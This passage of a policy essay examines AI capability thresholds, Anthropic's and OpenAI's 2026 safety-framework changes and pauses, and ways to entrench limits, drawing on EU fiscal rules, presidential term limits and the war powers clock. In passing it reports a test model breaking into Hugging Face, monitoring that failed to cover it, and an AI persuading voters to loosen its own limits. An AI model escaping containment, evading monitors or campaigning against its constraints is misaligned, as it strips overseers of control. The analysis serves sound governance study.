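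When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards anyway. But it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for anyone else to act. A threshold can serve as a focal point only if it is obvious when it has been crossed.

Anthropic's next reason was that governments had moved slowly. Some, including California, New York and the European Union, had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the company saw little progress on safety at the US federal level, where officials had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

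Anthropic argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. RAND's top security standard is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

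Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that the world could become more dangerous if one careful developer paused while others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

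Ambiguity is a poor reason to remove a response, though it is a good reason to respond early with measures that impose little burden, as Anthropic did with biology. The security argument is better, because if a developer cannot meet a security requirement, promising to meet it or stop amounts to promising to stop. The case for keeping that promise then depends on whether stopping alone would do more good than harm, and nobody has evidence on that because no leading developer has tried it for long.

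Anthropic also says it rejected the alternative of keeping the old promise and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would be easy to comply. Outsiders would have found that much harder to spot than an open repeal, which at least has a date and a text that people can object to.

### The version now in force

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

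Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway. Anthropic has also kept a conditional form of its earlier commitment to pause. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong safety case. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

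Anthropic can change the policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Changing the freight company's tripwire, by comparison, requires a two-thirds vote of shareholders after six months' notice.

One threshold in version 3.4 comes close to covering accumulated power. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to act on their own and to deceive. Such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in governments. A model could cross it simply because people came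 to trust the model with more. But Anthropic gives no figure for heavy reliance, and its planned response is to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports, so the threshold is closer to a disclosure rule than to a cap.

Other plans are public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One was to become, by January 2027, as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026. A non-binding goal can therefore motivate people, though meeting this one required staff to build something useful and did not require Anthropic to hold back a product.

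### When it is expensive to admit a crossing

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 sketch of tripwire capabilities helped to popularise the term, defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He also objects that burdensome responses give whoever does the measuring a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Staff who know that such a finding would halt the company's main project can, without lying, ask for another test or interpret a doubtful result generously.

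The break-even formula for false alarms and misses, F/(F + M), shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a needless pause causes a developer a loss of 1 unit, and a missed danger causes the world a loss of 99 units. For the world as a whole, the developer should declare a crossing at a 1 per cent chance. But if only 1 of those 99 units would fall on the developer, its own break-even point is 50 per cent. If declaring a crossing instead obliges the developer only to do extra work, at a loss of 0.01 units, its break-even point falls to about 1 per cent, the level that is best for the world.

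Developers will therefore measure honestly if the response to crossing a threshold is easy to carry out, but that response may not do much about the danger. A more disruptive response might stop the danger, if anyone admits that the threshold has been crossed. An outside auditor could do the measuring instead, as at the freight company, but this works only if the auditor can see the evidence and publish its findings.

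### The crossing of November 2026

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed in either of two cases. The first is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. This doubling must plausibly be due to automation, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

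Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic had been close to this threshold for some time. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen the private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible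 that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. This is just below the threshold of 2, in the zone of ambiguity. Zinner also reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, using only the public version, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part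 in the assessment.

Four days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed. Zinner reports that the declaration appeared in an amended prospectus for the company's initial public offering and was based on what Anthropic expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Zinner found no separate announcement. An earlier amendment had acknowledged that the company had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

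Under version 2.1, the corresponding threshold called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats. It also plans to run ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results. Even the requirement for an outside review may not apply yet, because it covers reports on models that themselves cross the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it.

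The episode fits Karnofsky's point. Once crossing a threshold no longer meant pausing, Anthropic declared one crossed based on a forecast, although it could have waited for firmer evidence. But Anthropic may also have been responding to METR, which had just published its doubts, or to American law, which punishes companies that mislead investors in a prospectus. We can't separate these influences from one case.

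It also shows how late a threshold on results can be triggered. Cotra estimates how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Because progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, those methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so four to nine times as much labour would be needed. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

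In this simple model, AI would supply half of the effective labour once that labour had doubled, and nine-tenths once it had grown tenfold. At the doubling, better methods would be arriving only 1.4 times as fast, so a threshold on AI's share of the work would be crossed much earlier than one on the pace of results. The freight company measures unexamined spending rather than profits for much the same reason.

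### The critics' case

Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would drop policies like this once they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, complained of "moving the goalposts" in its Summer 2026 index.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every such promise by an AI company as worthless. These observers also worry about the example this sets, because they see little reason for other companies to make such a commitment if the one best known for caution can't keep it.

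The critics have a good argument. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would harm the developer's interests, as it would when rivals are racing and governments are passive. Anthropic cited both conditions as reasons to withdraw its promise, though competition was foreseeable in 2023. The timing also counts against the company, because it withdrew the promise two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out a threshold crossing, and declared a more serious crossing less than nine months later.

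Changing thresholds often is a problem in itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers updates to two thresholds since the previous report, those for automated research and novel weapons. Each update may have been an improvement. Version 3.1, for instance, settled whether "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress or to researchers' productivity, which are very different. But employees, journalists and rival companies cannot easily unite in support of a threshold if they have to keep checking what it is.

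Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned from the start that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, people who thought the company had bound itself irrevocably were mistaken, though Karnofsky grants that the impression was easy to get. That is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise. It also doesn't rebut the critics' main point, because a company isn't bound by a commitment it can drop at will.

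OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly. But if every developer adopts such a clause, one careless release gives all of them grounds to relax their requirements, and each can then cite the others as justification.

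### When developers did hold back

Developers have also made real sacrifices for safety. The record looks different depending on whether they did so because of a threshold, an incident or their own discretion.

| Date | What the developer did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards | A threshold that it might have crossed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and put its largest run on hold | A threshold that it might have crossed, and an incident |
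| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Discretion, after its safeguards fell short of its own standard |
| November 2026 | Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks | Discretion |

The activation of ASL-3 is the clearest success for a threshold. Anthropic was not sure that its models had reached the level, but it acted as though they had. It credits the policy with pushing staff to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The threshold had an effect before it was crossed, because people prepared the response in advance. Anthropic also describes the cost as reasonable, so the case is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the cost were unreasonable.

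OpenAI's August pause is the closest any developer has come to stopping expensive work because of a threshold set in advance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company stopped work on an unreleased model, Astra, after finding that it might meet the "critical" threshold for cyber attacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Because the two causes coincided, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold would have led to a pause without the embarrassment of the break-in.

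OpenAI responded to the possible crossing by rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, saying that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. The first changes made the rules stricter, although critics fear that developers will respond to crossed thresholds by rewriting them. OpenAI now requires constant monitoring whenever it applies reinforcement learning to models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed.

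The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke out, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Any safeguard that starts at a set level of ability has this weakness, since a dangerous model will go without it if the developer underestimates the model's ability. Similarly, an auditor who visited only the companies known to delegate heavily to AI would miss any that did so without the auditor's knowledge.

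OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An incident like this is much easier to recognise than a rise in ability. Gradual accumulation of power produces few incidents, so a company that pauses only after an incident may never pause.

News reports conflated several decisions that Anthropic announced on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable ones. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,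 2026) reports that the separate six-week delay applies to the training of the next model, and that Anthropic may extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the training delay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The declared threshold crossing of 10 November may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's plans for that threshold did not include a delay. The pause on releases looks more like a response to a rule, since the classifiers fell short of a standard. But Anthropic set the standard and judged the result, and it had published no commitment to stop releases if the classifiers fell short.

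These decisions are good evidence that a developer can hold back without an external rule. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others, which is a sacrifice for a company in a race. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. That might mean that caution does a company less harm than developers fear, but the price may have risen for other reasons, such as rumours over the same weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking.

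Discretion can also respond to problems that the rules' writers didn't foresee, but it gives outsiders no standard to hold the company to. Anthropic has not published how much progress would satisfy it in January, so if training starts then, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards improved or the company got tired of waiting. The people who decide will also be under whatever pressure exists in January, like Gandhi deciding whether to take the next pill after he has taken several.

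Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also argues for legislation that would slow the whole field. Ortutay reports that one option is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports keeping state laws and liability alongside any federal rules, but considers even the industry's best current practice "woefully inadequate".

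Amodei would also require every developer to wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that the proposed industry-wide wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

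## Making a threshold hard to relax

Anthropic's thresholds last only as long as its leaders want them to. An entrenched rule is harder to loosen than an ordinary one. The freight company entrenches its 20 per cent limit on unexamined spending by requiring a two-thirds shareholder vote and six months' notice to change it.

### Methods of entrenchment

The most familiar method requires more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it. If a simple majority of shareholders can lower the spending limit to 15 per cent but only two-thirds can raise it to 25, the holders of just over a third of the shares can block an increase. Someone then has to decide which changes count as loosening. Replacing the spending limit with a strict limit on the number of AI agents might sound like tightening, but it would let a single agent spend the whole budget.

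A delay between the vote and the change gives lenders and the drivers' union time to object. It also stops managers from raising the limit in the week they are about to cross it. A stronger version requires two votes a year apart, because people who want a looser rule can try every year and would otherwise have to win only once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a majority favours loosening, regardless of what happened the year before. The chance that the rule will be loosened within ten years is 97 per cent if one vote is enough, but about 50 per cent if majorities have to agree in two consecutive years.

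Permission can also lapse unless people renew it. Shareholders might let the system direct 20 per cent of spending without review for one year, after which the limit drops to 5 per cent unless they vote to renew the higher one. Deadlock then reduces the system's power, as it would under O'Keefe's proposal to ban government AI unless Congress approves it.

Another method is to give control of the rule to an outsider who gains nothing from loosening it, like the friend who holds Gandhi's valuables. A bank could play this role for the freight company by writing the 20 per cent limit into a loan contract. The company could then exceed the limit only by getting the bank's consent or repaying the loan.

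Several parties can also agree to bind themselves only if the others do. A hundred freight companies might sign a pledge that takes effect once companies with 80 per cent of the trucks have joined. Companies can safely sign early, because the pledge does not bind them until most of their rivals face the same limit. But companies that stay out gain the most, and if the pledge lapses whenever membership falls below 80 per cent, one large company could release all the others by leaving.

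Lawmakers have tried all of these methods outside AI, with very mixed results.

### The EU's 3 per cent deficit limit

Governments in the European Union agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP, because heavy borrowing by one country can hurt others that share its currency. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* compares their budgets with four numerical rules on the deficit, the debt, the growth of spending, and the deficit adjusted for booms and slumps. From 1998 to 2021, governments complied in slightly more than half of cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied in two-thirds or more of theirs, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied in a third or less.

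In November 2003 the Commission wanted to step up its procedure against Germany and France for excessive deficits, but the decision belonged to the Council, where the governments themselves vote, and the Council refused. A reform in 2005 then shifted the emphasis to the adjusted deficit. The economic argument for this was good, since tax revenue falls in a recession and cutting spending to stay under 3 per cent can make the recession worse. But governments almost certainly accepted the argument partly because two of the largest had broken the rule.

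Every reform, including the one in 2024, has kept the 3 per cent figure, but governments have tightened some of the rules around it and loosened others. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60 per cent of GDP had to remove a twentieth of the excess each year, so a country at 120 per cent had to cut its debt by about 3 percentage points. Since 2025, the tracker has counted such a country as compliant if it cuts 1 point.

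Governments apparently learned to treat even a small tolerance as part of their allowance. From 2011, officials counted a country as broadly compliant if it missed its required adjustment by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. Over the following years, the average miss among countries that fell short moved towards 0.5 per cent.

Independent monitors seem to help. Countries that set up fiscal watchdogs before 2011 had compliance rates about 20 percentage points higher than those that did so later, although governments that favor balanced budgets may also be more likely to set up watchdogs. Between 1995 and 2015, EU governments were also more likely to obey fiscal rules when an independent body issued alerts in real time. They complied more often with rules that were part of a coalition agreement too, which gives some support for mutual commitments, perhaps because a party can leave the coalition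 if its partners break the agreement.

The EU has tried to combine outside pressure with national commitment. *Enforcement of Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Busse and Jankovics, 2021) describes the Fiscal Compact of 2012, in which 22 countries agreed to back the European rules with national ones. The compact's core is a mechanism for correcting deviations, which gives domestic institutions a part in enforcement, a task the Council had performed badly.

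### Presidential term limits

A term limit takes a country's most powerful job away from the person best placed to keep it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final term was due to end in or after 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay, and two-thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded. The limit therefore failed roughly two times in nine, a rather good record given the stakes. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried, so the limit failed about one time in three.

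None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They all looked for a lawful way round it.

| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Get the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and start counting again | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

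Amendments usually need a supermajority, which is the kind of protection the freight company's shareholders chose. But Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance was the reason most failed amendments did not pass. An amendment is a public event, so parties, unions, students and churches that agree on little else can all oppose it at once. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. President Chiluba of Zambia backed down the day before an amendment was due in parliament, after realising it might lose.

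The term limit also deters some attempts to stay in office, which the figures therefore don't count. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted wanting to stay on but said the idea did not progress because it could not have succeeded.

Courts did much worse than the public at enforcing term limits. Colombia's constitutional court stopped President Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, and Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that had halted an attempt. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president, sometimes by interpreting away a clear limit. A body is not independent of the person it restrains if its members owe that person their jobs.

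Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office temporarily than one that bars them permanently, because they can hope to return. Their absence also gives rival politicians time to grow stronger. A similar rule might work for AI, such as one requiring the freight company to plan its routes without the system for one month every year. Managers would probably accept that more readily than a permanent ban, and the planners would stay in practice.

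### The 60-day war clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, in response to the Vietnam War. It requires a president to tell Congress about hostilities within 48 hours and to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves them or there is an emergency (Zengerle, 2026, *Explainer-Congress has backed Iran war powers resolutions. Now what?*). On paper, the president's permission to continue hostilities expires automatically.

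American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the deadline for Congress to approve the war fell on 1 May. President Trump told Congress in a letter that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although attacks continued and American ships were still blockading Iranian ports. The same letter made clear that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). Legal experts doubted that his argument would survive in court.

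Members of Congress objected, and by early June the Senate had considered seven resolutions on the war and the House four. Later that month the Senate adopted a House resolution by 50 votes to 48, but ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) describes it as symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance". To bind the president, a resolution would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The 1973 law was meant to make a president win majorities in Congress to continue a war past 60 days, but in practice the support of 34 of the 100 senators is enough.

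In July the president notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on the 7th, which opened a new 60-day window (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Senators from both parties questioned whether restarting the clock was a way around the law (IANS, *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). That month the House voted again to direct an end to the war, with four Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026). The new window would have closed by mid-September. On 24 September the Senate rejected another resolution, 50 to 49 (Reuters, *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, 2026).

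Restarting the clock splits one long period into several short ones, much as the freight company's system might split an engine repair into five orders. If every ceasefire resets the count, a president can fight for 59 days, pause and begin again. A time limit on AI delegation would have the same loophole if a company could reset it by switching the system off for a weekend. Limiting a running total, such as days of hostilities in any twelve months, would close the loophole.

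One response to the war's length did take effect. In June, government watchdogs began a legally required review and acknowledged that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days, even though officials still maintained that it was over (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*). The watchdogs could act because they did not need the president to agree that the war was continuing, but a review is also much easier to start than a withdrawal.

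### Why some lines held better than others

Term limits held best of the three. Nobody can dispute the date on which a term ends, and a president who wants to stay usually needs other people to do something in public, such as pass an amendment. Under the war clock, the president decides whether hostilities exist, and opponents have to assemble the votes. The deficit limit falls in between, because the deficit is a published figure but the governments that break the limit also vote on the consequences.

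Public opposition matters only when people have a way to act on it. In polling that Zengerle cites, only 36 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes on Iran, but the war went on. Opponents of a third term, by contrast, had a specific bill to defeat and a deadline for doing so.

These comparisons are rough, because a war can seem urgent in a way that a third term does not, and 2026 is only one episode in the history of the war clock. Still, they suggest some improvements to the freight company's tripwire. The auditor who already does the counting should also publish the result. A higher limit should lapse unless shareholders renew it, so that the managers have to win a vote each time.

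### When an AI system can win the vote

An AI system that argues well enough could persuade people to loosen its limits lawfully, and none of the methods above forbids that. Rwanda's change to its presidential term limits illustrates how this might happen. President Paul Kagame was highly popular after years of economic recovery, and about 3.6 million of the country's 6 million voters signed petitions asking for a change that would let him run again. The amendment needed three-quarters of both chambers of parliament and a majority in a referendum. It passed easily in parliament and won 98.9 per cent of the popular vote. Versteeg and colleagues found almost no opposition to the change, which allowed Kagame to stay until 2034.

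An AI system that had made deliveries cheaper and hospitals quicker could become popular in the same way, without telling any lies. This is a serious problem for entrenchment, because popular resistance saved most of the term limits that survived an attack, and a persuasive system would weaken that resistance.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, one conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100, or by 6.3 if people had read the chatbot's instructions. The table uses these figures to estimate how much support loosening a rule would need before the campaign in order to pass, if every voter then had one such conversation. It assumes that opinions about loosening the rule follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that everyone above 50 votes to loosen it.

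| Votes needed to loosen the rule | Starting support needed, instructions hidden | Starting support needed, instructions disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31% | 40% |
| Two-thirds | 47% | 57% |

With a simple majority rule and hidden instructions, the system could win even if fewer than a third of voters agreed with it at the start. A two-thirds rule and disclosure are both worth having, because together they would require the system to start with a comfortable majority. The calculation overstates the danger from a single conversation, since real voters hear other arguments and have time to forget, but it may greatly understate what a trusted assistant could do over several years.

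A delay helps if people spend it away from the system that persuaded them. If the system keeps advising them every day, six months' notice gives it six more months to argue. Permissions that expire every year have a similar weakness. The system has to persuade people again at each renewal, but this may get easier as they come to rely on it.

Outside bodies offer a better defence if their members can work without AI. Winning over five of nine judges may be easier than winning over millions of voters, but nine judges can decide a case about AI limits without AI advice, and an entire electorate could not be expected to do so. The judges would need human staff to check the evidence, and lawyers would have to disclose any AI help with their arguments. The disclosure rule would be hard to enforce, because a lawyer can retype an AI system's reasoning.

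Dividing the decision among several bodies helps only if they get their advice from different sources. Suppose five bodies must all agree to loosen a rule, and an AI system has an even chance of persuading each one. If the chances are independent, all five will agree about 3 per cent of the time. If all five consult the same model and react to it in the same way, they will all agree 50 per cent of the time. This is a reason to keep at least one of the bodies free of AI advice.

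None of these measures would hold indefinitely if the public kept wanting the threshold removed, and perhaps none should. If well-informed people still favoured a looser limit after years of hearing both sides, a rule that overrode them would itself take power away from them. But people who depend on AI for their information may be unable to tell whether they are well informed.

### The cost of entrenching a mistake

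A line can also be wrong, or become wrong while nobody touches it. When the EU adopted its fiscal rules, the cash value of its economies was growing by about 5 per cent a year. If a country runs a steady deficit, its debt settles at roughly the deficit divided by the growth rate:

debt = 3% ÷ 5% = 60% of GDP

The EU limits government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and debt to 60 per cent. If nominal GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, a constant 3 per cent deficit leads to debt of about 60 per cent of GDP, so a government that obeyed the deficit rule would usually satisfy the debt rule too. Growth then slowed. At 3 per cent growth, the same deficit leads to debt of about 100 per cent of GDP, so obeying the unchanged deficit limit no longer kept debt within the debt limit.

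AI changes much faster than European growth rates. Suppose the freight company learns that its 20 per cent limit is needlessly strict, perhaps because planted-error tests show that the system almost never makes a serious mistake and the staff have kept their skills. The limit costs the company $1.6 million a year in lost savings, so six months' notice would cost $800,000, and a rule that nobody could change for ten years would cost $16 million. If the limit proves too loose, a simple majority can tighten it, so entrenchment adds little to the harm from that mistake.

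This favours supermajorities and short delays over permanent rules. The supermajority requirement could itself expire after five years unless shareholders renew it. That would protect the limit while people understand it least, without binding a later generation that knows more.

The EU dealt with its outdated number partly by adding more sophisticated measures, but these had drawbacks too. Estimating the adjusted deficit involves judgement, and officials have a great deal of discretion when they apply the rules. In 2007, more than 80 per cent of member states met the simple deficit and debt rules, but only a few would have met the spending rule, which the EU adopted in 2011 and which was designed to discount the temporary effects of booms. The good headline figures gave a false sense of safety just before the financial crisis. After the spending rule took effect, compliance with it again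 fell in the good years before the pandemic, and officials let this pass because the headline figures looked healthy.

Because a simple number goes out of date and a refined one gives people more to argue about, it seems best for AI to entrench the choice of auditor, the response when the threshold is crossed and the voting rules more firmly than the number itself. The freight company's shareholders might let the auditor move the limit anywhere between 15 and 25 per cent, provided it publishes its reasons first, and still require the two-thirds vote to go outside that range. The auditor could then correct an error quickly, but the managers could not escape the rule altogether.

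### Whether limits are only stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even well-placed limits will last. The more value a limit gives up, they argue, the stronger the incentive to get around it, so limits are only stopgaps unless they are widely adopted. Part of that value is the money saved by using AI, since employing people means complying with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI systems. Investors also prefer companies that can grow by copying software over those that have to train people.

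A simple model shows what entrenchment can do about this. Suppose it costs K to get a rule loosened, including lawyers, lobbyists and advertising, and that opponents make a serious attempt once the value they lose each year exceeds K. If that value doubles every d years, making the rule k times as expensive to change delays the attempt by:

extra time = d × log₂(k)

If the value lost by keeping a rule doubles every two years, making the rule ten times as hard to change extends its life by about 6.6 years. If the lost value doubles every year, the extension is about 3.3 years. Each further tenfold increase adds only the same number of years. On these assumptions, Kulveit and colleagues are right, because a loss that doubles forever eventually exceeds any finite amount of entrenchment.

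Term limits are a partial counterexample. Presidents have much to gain from staying in office, yet most leave on time. But the gains from overstaying go mainly to the president and a circle of allies, while many others stand to lose. Companies, shareholders and customers would share the gains from looser AI limits, while the loss of human control would be spread thinly across many people and come later. The coalition for loosening AI limits could therefore be much larger than the coalition for keeping any president in office.

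Wide adoption gives a company less reason to relax a limit, because much of the limit's cost comes from losing contracts to rivals without one. If every freight company obeys, customers pay somewhat more, but no company loses a contract because of the rule. Companies still have an incentive to cheat, since one that secretly broke the limit would have an advantage over all the others, so an agreement to adopt the limit must include checks on compliance.

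A stopgap can still be useful. Six extra years would let researchers find out how much people can delegate before they lose the ability to take decisions back, and companies could keep enough trained staff to act on the findings. If nobody uses the time, the limit only postpones the problem, and the people who face it later may be less able to deal with it.

### How far international agreement has come

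Wide adoption ultimately requires agreement between countries, since a company or its customers can move. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Governments are very unlikely to meet that deadline. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they do, the framework could arrive almost a year after the original deadline.

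Some governments have moved closer to the idea of a tripwire. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify that countries comply, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

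Verification by an outside body is a promising feature, because the war clock lacks it. But the proposed response is a meeting, where states would still have to decide what to do. Nobody has yet agreed on the thresholds either, and they would concern what models can do, not how much people delegate to them.

A bigger problem is that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore did, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, so these countries cannot remove the competitive pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The signatories could still require testing of AI models sold in their markets, which are large enough for developers to care about. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

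Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that leading AI and technology firms signed an accord to police themselves after a White House meeting in September. A company that breaks a morally binding promise risks its reputation, which carries some weight with customers and staff. But the accord leaves each company to judge its own conduct, an arrangement that worked badly when EU finance ministers voted on their own deficits.

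A conditional treaty might achieve more than another appeal. Countries could agree now to cap what AI systems may direct without human review, with the cap taking effect only once the United States and China had both joined, so no country would lose business by signing early. Either of those two could still refuse, but it would then have to explain why it rejected a cap that would also bind its main rival.

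## A worked example: AI agents that approve public purchases

Public purchasing is a good place to try out a complete tripwire, because governments record their contracts and often publish them. The purchasing agency and all the figures here are invented. The agency spends $8 billion a year on supplies for hospitals, schools and offices. AI agents approve 2 per cent of that spending, or $160 million, without human review, and the share doubles every nine months. A person must approve any purchase above $250,000.

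The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys supplies and spare parts for American forces, has already automated many of its purchases with software simpler than AI agents. Its automated system made 151,311 awards worth $1.086 billion in the year to May 2024, according to *DLA’s Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025). Thirty people ran the programme, and doing the same work by hand would have taken more than 400 additional specialists. By September 2026, nearly 200 AI agents were also running autonomously at the agency, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026).

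### Placing the line

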